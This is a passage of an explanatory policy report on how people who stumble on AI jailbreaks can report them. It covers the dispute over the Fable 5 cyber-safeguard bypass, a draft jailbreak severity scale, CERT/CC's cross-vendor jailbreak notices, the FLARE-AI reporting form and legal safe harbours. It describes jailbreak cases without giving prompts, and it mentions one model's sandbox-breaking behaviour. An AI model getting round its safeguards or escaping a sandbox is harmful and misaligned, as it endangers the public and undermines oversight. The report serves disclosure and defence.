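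Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report for Anthropic, went further than the company. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and had not bypassed the safeguards at all. She considered the code that others called proofs of concept to be scripts for testing repairs. The same code can be both, because one way to test a repair is to attempt the attack and see whether it still works, and its danger depends on who runs it and against whose system.

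Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about the fix, because within weeks Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, as she had warned. That problem may since have eased. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

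Everyone who assessed the report had something at stake. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and its best models were offline. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so the suspension hurt Amazon too. But Amazon also had government customers who expected warnings about security risks. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising. She also runs a company that sells help with handling vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer.

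Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that an unnamed official objected to Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her technical argument. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris says they had not read the report. Their letter is therefore better evidence that defenders value such models than that this finding was minor.

The closest thing to a neutral assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI was judging the whole system, so its assessment doesn't establish how dangerous Amazon's technique was.

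### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies and their customers can rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale has four axes, and Anthropic was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

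| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
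| Ease of weaponisation | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

An assessor first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the finding is rated CJS-0 (informational) and the assessment ends. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores from all four axes, and the total determines a provisional level. The levels above CJS-0 are CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

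An assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. The assessor might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. Other reasons are that no fix will be available soon, or that the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known problem.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a simple database attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0.

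Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component used by a vast number of programs. Suppose that in December 2021 someone had jailbroken a model to find this flaw, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned a way into systems before anyone was defending against it. If the jailbreak worked only for this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, lowering its total score. The assessor could then have raised the final level because the output was so dangerous.

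Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. The model does the same thing as in the earlier case, but the flaw is now famous and the attacker could find it with any scanner, so the capability gain is zero. The assessor stops there and records CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try.

A level can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes the model or the prompt. It can become too low as well as too high, because a technique that gets nothing new from one model may get something much more dangerous from its successor. So a developer would need to rescore old jailbreaks whenever it releases a stronger model.

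If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Officials could have accepted the scale and still rejected that score, because they feared what else the technique might produce. The scale could not have settled the dispute without further tests, but it would have made clear that the dispute was about capability gain.

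By early December 2026, no revised version of the scale appears to have been published, and no government or other developer appears to have publicly and formally adopted it. Other schemes were already competing with it. CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks by how widely they work, whether they keep working through long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the output is, and how many people could obtain them. The software security non-profit OWASP was developing a score for AI vulnerabilities in general. Until companies agree on one scheme, someone who reports a jailbreak to several of these companies may get incompatible ratings.

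### Whether an accidental finder could use it

The linguist could not score capability gain herself, because she would have to know what existing tools can do and whether the model's answer would help an expert. Moussouris could make that judgement after years in vulnerability research, but the government did not accept it.

The linguist could help with the other axes. She knows how many attempts the prompt needed, how much she had to reword it, and whether it is already in a public repository. She may also know whether it worked on several subjects. If she guesses a level and gets it wrong, her report may be dismissed, so it makes more sense for her to send these facts and leave the scoring to the company.

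Keeping a technique secret can reduce its score on the discoverability axis, so a private report might look less urgent than one about a prompt already posted online. That is reasonable if the technique took months of expert work, but less so if the linguist came across the prompt while writing a dataset, because someone else could find it the same way.

The linguist would need less judgement to use a rival score, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which rates a jailbreak from 0 to 10 based partly on how many companies, models and subjects it affects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes automated checks that rate how much prohibited content an answer contains, on subjects including drugs and chemical and biological threats. The linguist could count the affected companies without any security training. But she would still need dangerous answers for the automated checks to rate, and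 a high rating would not show whether the same information was in a textbook.

Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't cover the linguist's hateful sentences, the health researchers' false articles or the self-harm instructions that Schoene and Canca obtained. It also excludes chemical and biological weapons, so it would apply to her weapons answers only if they concerned hacking.

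Extending the scale to other harms would take more than new examples. The rule about zero capability gain works fairly well for hateful sentences, which are easy to get elsewhere, but it would work badly for self-harm. A chatbot that gives a suicidal person lethal instructions may cause a death even if the same instructions are on a website, because the person might not have found or trusted it. Disinformation is also hard to score because much of its harm comes from volume.

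Another weakness is that a developer helped write the scale for judging its own models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores and would prefer an outside body such as OWASP. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project. The project also includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

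Nobody may lower a computed level, but this rule limits a developer's discretion only after someone has scored the axes. If a developer gives its own model's jailbreak a zero for capability gain, the process ends immediately with a floor of CJS-0. In the Amazon case, that score would have rested on Anthropic's own tests. Independent grading would address this problem more directly than a different formula.

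Even a trusted score shouldn't determine the response alone. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw, and that the US government has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The same jailbreak is also more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

### Telling the government

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon told the developer first and the government very soon after. In some cases there are good reasons to involve a government, which can warn the operators of power grids or banks, test the technique on several companies' models, and press a developer that ignores a report. Barton-Cooper offered his unredacted findings to government AI safety institutes as well as to the affected companies.

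The Fable 5 order shows the risk that a finder will have little control over a report once officials have it. The government acted about a day after Jassy's conversations, before the parties had agreed on what the finding meant. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government, according to Nolan. Outside researchers might also hesitate to come forward if they think an honest report could cut off a product that millions of people use.

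A bypass reported only to the developer may still reach the government. Anthropic has promised to notify US officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards. US officials have also taken an interest in other companies' models. They asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Someone worried about where a report will go should ask the company before sending the full prompt.

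For most accidental discoveries, the finder should tell the developers first, since they can block the prompt and usually have better means of checking the bypass. Telling a government at the same time makes sense if the bypass gives detailed help with a weapon or if someone is already using it to cause harm. Telling a government also makes sense if a company has ignored a serious report past the date the finder set.

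Bypass reports are best sent to a technical body such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute. CNAS recommends that the US government reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond. A technical body can run these tests, whereas Jassy spoke to a Treasury Secretary who had to rely on other people's descriptions.

The wording of the report matters more when officials will read it. If the linguist has seen three weapons answers and no expert has checked them, she should say so and not call her prompt a national security threat. She should list the models she tried and say whether any gave the same answers without the prompt. She should also say what she hasn't tested, so that readers don't take missing evidence as a sign that the bypass is harmless or unlimited.

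## Proposals for shared reporting and legal protection

The linguist has to send her report to several companies with different rules, and most of them have promised her no legal protection. Researchers have been proposing remedies for both problems since at least 2024. Most proposals borrow from software security, and few deal directly with people who find a bypass by accident.

### Flaws that are not security holes

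Cattell and colleagues want people to be able to report an AI flaw without first proving that it is a security vulnerability. They propose that each developer publish a card describing the intent and scope of its whole system. The intent is what the system is for and how well it should work. The scope includes known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year.

A finder would submit the input, the output, and an explanation of how the two contradict the card. The developer would check whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour departs from the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential company data. The developer would also keep the samples and rerun them automatically, because a flaw fixed in one model can return in the next.

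If a card listed help with weapons as blocked, the linguist would only have to show that the system provided it. If the card listed hateful text for training detectors as allowed, she could leave those sentences out of her report. Automatic retesting would also spare her from trying her prompt on each new generation of models, as Barton-Cooper did with his.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the card. One sample scope statement from Cattell and colleagues describes a language model with no protections and excludes reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. A company could exclude jailbreaks in the same way, and the panel would then have to uphold its rejection of a jailbreak report. Customers might think less of a company that publicly declined to vouch for its safeguards, but the linguist would still have nowhere to send her prompt.

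Organisers tested much of the scheme in 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants received detailed model cards and prepared reports with statistical evidence, and that an independent panel settled disputes. The event showed that the process can work for people who have set aside a weekend to look for flaws. A researcher with a paper due in three weeks would probably find it much harder to prepare a statistically sound report.

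### A standard report and broader programmes

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. Its 34 authors included staff from Google, Microsoft and several bug bounty platforms. It calls for a standard flaw report, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and better ways of passing reports to everyone affected.

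*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre, Appel et al.) says a flaw report should identify the system, give the times, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name the policies it violates, and include tags that help the recipient decide how urgent it is. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answers appear.

FLARE-AI, the open-source tool developed from this plan, turns the list into an online form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The linguist might fill in the main fields as follows.

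| Field | The linguist's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Her name and university email address |
| Affected systems | Three named models and their versions, each used through the company's API. She has not tested other companies' models. |
| Time and place | The date and time of each answer, and her country |
| Has harm already occurred? | Not as far as she knows |
| Could someone misuse the flaw? | Yes |
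| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
| Description | A prompt written to produce hateful sentences for a detector also gets answers to dangerous questions about weapons. All three models refuse the same questions without it. |
| Impact | Possible physical harm to the public. No weapons expert has checked the answers. |
| Potential policy violations | Each company's ban on helping people make weapons |
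| Steps to reproduce | She will send the full prompt to each company's safety team through a secure channel. |
| Frequency | One attempt on each model, all successful |
| Evidence | One answer with the technical details removed |
| Technical cause | Unknown |
| Publication plans | The prompt is not yet public. Her paper is due in three weeks, and she will remove the prompt from the paper and code. She proposes a 45-day embargo on the method. |

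The frequency entry is weak evidence, because a prompt that works only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of working three times in a row. But the field is optional in FLARE-AI, so she can submit the report as it is and leave further testing to the companies.

She can't know the technical cause. Academics who reviewed an early version of the form pointed out that outsiders rarely know whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions caused a flaw, especially in a closed model. It should reassure her that the designers also added the word "potential" to the "policy violations" field after testing, because reviewers thought the original name might look like an admission of wrongdoing by the person reporting.

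A researcher's publication plans may be the most urgent entry in a report, since a company can use them to work out how long it has to respond. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about public disclosure. The forms also differed in most other respects. For example, OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one run by the research organisation MITRE had 53. Anonymity matters to a student who fears losing an account, but only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

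Longpre and Appel also want companies to accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws, not just security flaws, and to offer more than an email address for reporting them. Finders could stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company worked on a fix. Under this proposal, a company could no longer close the linguist's report merely because it concerned the content of a model's answers.

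Broader programmes would bring in more reports, and software programmes are already struggling with the flaws that AI finds. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July described heavier workloads at every stage, from sorting reports to fixing flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, cites a forecast of about 66,000 catalogued software flaws this year. Jailbreak reports could multiply even faster, because anyone can change a few words in a known prompt and submit it again.

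A standard form helps with this only if it lets staff discard reports quickly. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI suggested software that groups reports with similar meaning, so that fifty versions of one prompt would count as one flaw. Another option is to set different rules for different kinds of flaw. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the AI evaluation group Transluce gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and of severe safeguard failures in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. It puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Under a rule like this, the weapons answers would go to the front of the queue, which would exclude reports of rude replies.

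### A centre that passes reports on

Even with a standard form and a broader programme, the linguist's report won't reach a company she hasn't thought of. Longpre and Appel therefore propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone who could help with a fix, potentially including model developers, the sites that host the models and the makers of apps built on them. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it. It would eventually tell the public about the flaws.

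The centre would take over the decisions that an accidental finder is least able to make. The linguist doesn't know which products run on the three models, and she can't judge whether a company that asks for another month needs it.

CERT/CC has already done this job for jailbreaks at least once. In April 2025 it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two techniques that each worked across chatbots with almost no change in wording. The first affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the second affected seven. A different person reported each technique, and the notice credits both people by name.

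The notice also shows how uneven coordination can be. CERT/CC told five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service but records no notification to Microsoft.

According to CERT/CC, various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but the notice includes a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC listed the other six companies' status as unknown and noted that it had received no statement from them. A respected intermediary can evidently deliver a report without getting a useful public answer, though its dated record shows who had been told.

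CERT/CC judged the two jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own but thought an attack was more likely because they worked so widely. It published a short description of how each one worked. That was probably acceptable for those techniques, but the linguist should tell any coordinator which details she wants withheld.

CERT/CC might also decline her case. On its page *Report a Vulnerability*, it asks people to try the vendor first and warns that it doesn't accept or answer every report. It gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors, public safety or national security, so her prompt would have a good chance of being accepted, much better than that of a jailbreak that made a single chatbot produce false health articles.

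### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI's designers released it on 1 July 2026 to supply such centres with reports, after consulting 49 people from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Someone who completes the form can download the report or choose organisations to receive it. The report is machine-readable, so a recipient's software can sort it without anyone retyping it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative published the designers' estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

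CERT/CC is one of the destinations for FLARE-AI reports. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute explains that someone who spots a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors' models have it. Her colleagues will review the reports and, if they think it's warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected companies.

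There is very little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works in practice. It launched as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. In the published tests, security researchers used early prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The tests exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. Nobody appears to have published the number of real reports filed since July or shown that any of them led to a repair. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and response times to future research.

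The testers were also experienced at reporting flaws. A fairer test for accidental finders would give the form to linguists and psychologists who had never filed a report, and count how many finished it and sent it to the right places. They could easily send it to the wrong ones, because FLARE-AI preselects suggested recipients, which can include incident databases as well as developers. The designers describe controls that would give databases less detail than developers, but the linguist would be safer leaving her prompt out of the form and checking each recipient herself.

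Keeping the prompt out of a report also reduces the danger of a leak. A central store of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing no reports, but every organisation that receives a report has its own copy. If twelve recipients each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. A coordinator could lower this risk by sending everyone a description first and giving the prompt only to companies whose models are affected.

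Government channels are also changing. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use the agency's new platform, VINCE-NT, from 17 November 2026. CERT/CC's older portal remains available for contacting CERT/CC itself, but a finder who uses it expecting CISA to act could wait in vain.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies could improve matters without waiting for a new institution. They want confidentiality agreements to cover only full prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They also want the agreements to let researchers tell governments and other affected developers what they found.

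Under such an agreement, the linguist could warn all three companies and eventually publish a paper about what happened. But the term "harmful answers" could still cover her dataset, so the agreement would need an exception for material that a researcher produced for another project before joining.

They also ask companies to publish the rubrics they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for a specialist to predict the result. An independent expert would hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Published rubrics would help a biologist more than a linguist, who couldn't apply a biosecurity rubric to her own finding. The linguist could still point to the appeal process if a company dismissed her.

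Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Someone who finds a bypass by accident needs this more than a professional does, because she can't time her discovery to fit a two-month contest. Companies would also share jailbreaks with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it more and to publish how much they use it. Otherwise, someone who reports a jailbreak to one member can't tell whether the others have heard about it.

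For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would do more than the coordination centre planned in 2025. It would grade each report against a standard agreed with the developers and bring in outside specialists to check dangerous answers. It would notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay her from a fund supplied by the companies, and release figures on how quickly each model was fixed.

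The clearinghouse comes closest to what the linguist needs. She could submit her prompt once, and a biologist or chemist could judge the answers she can't. But it would check the identity of everyone who submits a report and require them to accept confidentiality terms. These requirements would deter some criminals from using it to learn which attacks work, but they could also keep a nervous student from reporting. A sensible compromise would be to accept a first warning from anyone, anonymously if necessary, and ask for identification only before sharing anything confidential or paying a reward.

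Simultaneous notice to governments also needs care after the Fable 5 order. The clearinghouse could make a hasty response less likely by including its severity grade in the notice and stating what it had not yet tested.

A clearinghouse would be expensive to run because it would need secure storage, staff who answer messages all year, and specialists in several kinds of weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't estimate the total cost. If developers paid for everything, they could threaten to withdraw the money after an unwelcome grade. CERT/CC's notices are labelled as sponsored by CISA, and similar public funding would protect a clearinghouse from the companies but expose it to budget cuts. It could reduce costs by handling only severe jailbreaks and those that affect several companies, leaving hate speech and minor failures to the developers.

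In June 2026 a US executive order called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which is separate from the proposals for shared reporting. *Policy Pulse* describes the clearinghouse's task as checking software flaws that AI systems find and coordinating repairs, which wouldn't obviously cover the linguist's prompt.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports. It could also lead them to resist a clearinghouse, because its dated reports would carry an outside severity grade. In April 2026, OpenAI supported a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, but it later backed away from the bill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's initial support as a sign that such lawsuits worry the industry.

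The worry is reasonable, but a company that fixes a reported flaw within two weeks also has a dated record of acting responsibly. The clearinghouse mainly increases the legal risk for companies that do nothing, which is part of its purpose. Lawmakers could encourage companies to join by limiting the use of a report in court if the company repaired the flaw before the embargo ended. Blanket protection would be a mistake because companies could then collect reports and ignore them.

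### Terms of service and US law

Most people who find a bypass by accident are still more likely to have their account closed than to be sued. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre and colleagues want protection from punitive account bans as well as lawsuits.

Criminal prosecution seems much less likely. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to look at information doesn't exceed authorised access merely by looking at it for an improper reason. That case concerned a police database, but its reasoning suggests that a customer who sends a forbidden prompt through her own account doesn't violate the Act. Her defence would be weaker if the company banned her and she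 continued through a new account under another name.

In 2022 the Department of Justice also told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The word "solely" is a problem for the linguist because she was accessing the models to build a dataset. Another part of the policy gives her some protection by telling prosecutors not to bring cases based only on a breach of a website's terms. Neither part prevents a company from suing her.

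Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. The existing exemption for security research uses the same narrow definition, including the word "solely". In 2024 the Office refused to exempt research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

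In refusing the exemption, the Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' own controls and not from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't have solved them. Someone who finds a bypass by accident while rewording a request in a chat window probably isn't circumventing an access control. An exemption would matter more to a researcher who had to break through a technical barrier to examine a model.

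Advocates had another chance to petition in summer 2026. The US Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but the summary in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* doesn't show whether any of them covers AI research. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December, opponents' submissions on 22 February 2027, and replies on 22 March. Exemptions from this cycle would last from October 2027 to October 2030. Even if a petition succeeded, companies could still ban accounts and enforce their terms.

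Britain may offer even less protection. *Policy Pulse* reports on an analysis of a draft defence to the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's hacking law. Because the defence requires a particular professional charter, it would exclude linguists and cover only about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals. It would also protect only scanning.

### Voluntary safe harbours and the EU code

Companies can promise more than the law requires. HackerOne publishes standard safe harbour wording, much like CISA's sample, that its customers can adopt. In January 2026 it added a version for AI research, which includes limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. These promises bind only the companies that adopt them. They are also written for people testing a system, so the linguist would be relying on a company to interpret the wording broadly.

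The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a stronger promise. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing models or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused.

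Those terms would solve most of the linguist's problems, including account bans and open-ended embargoes, but they apply only to evaluators that a company has accepted under its own criteria.

| Protection | Who gives it | Does it cover someone who wasn't doing security research? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on charging under the hacking law | US Department of Justice | Not as a researcher, though a breach of terms alone shouldn't lead to charges |
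| Copyright exemption for security research | US Copyright Office | No, but ordinary prompting probably doesn't need it |
| HackerOne's standard wording | Companies that adopt it | Uncertain, because it is written for testers |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | No, only evaluators that the company accepts |
| Safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues | Companies, if they adopt it | Possibly, if the finder followed the company's research rules |

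The last of these looks most promising because it depends on how the finder behaved. Longpre and Appel propose that a company refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement, such as requirements to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly. The linguist could comply with these rules even though she hadn't read them when she wrote her prompt. A company could remove doubt by stating that the protection also applies to people who discover a bypass during other work, if they stop, secure the material and report it promptly.

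Companies may fear that such a promise would give criminals an excuse, since someone caught extracting weapons instructions could claim to be building a dataset. But a criminal would find it hard to meet the conditions, which require reporting the flaw before the company catches him and collecting no more than he needs to show it. A company could still suspend an account while it checked the story, as long as a person reviewed the case and restored access if the evidence supported the story. For the linguist, that evidence would include her drafts, the dates of her requests and a record of several thousand hateful sentences but only three answers about weapons.
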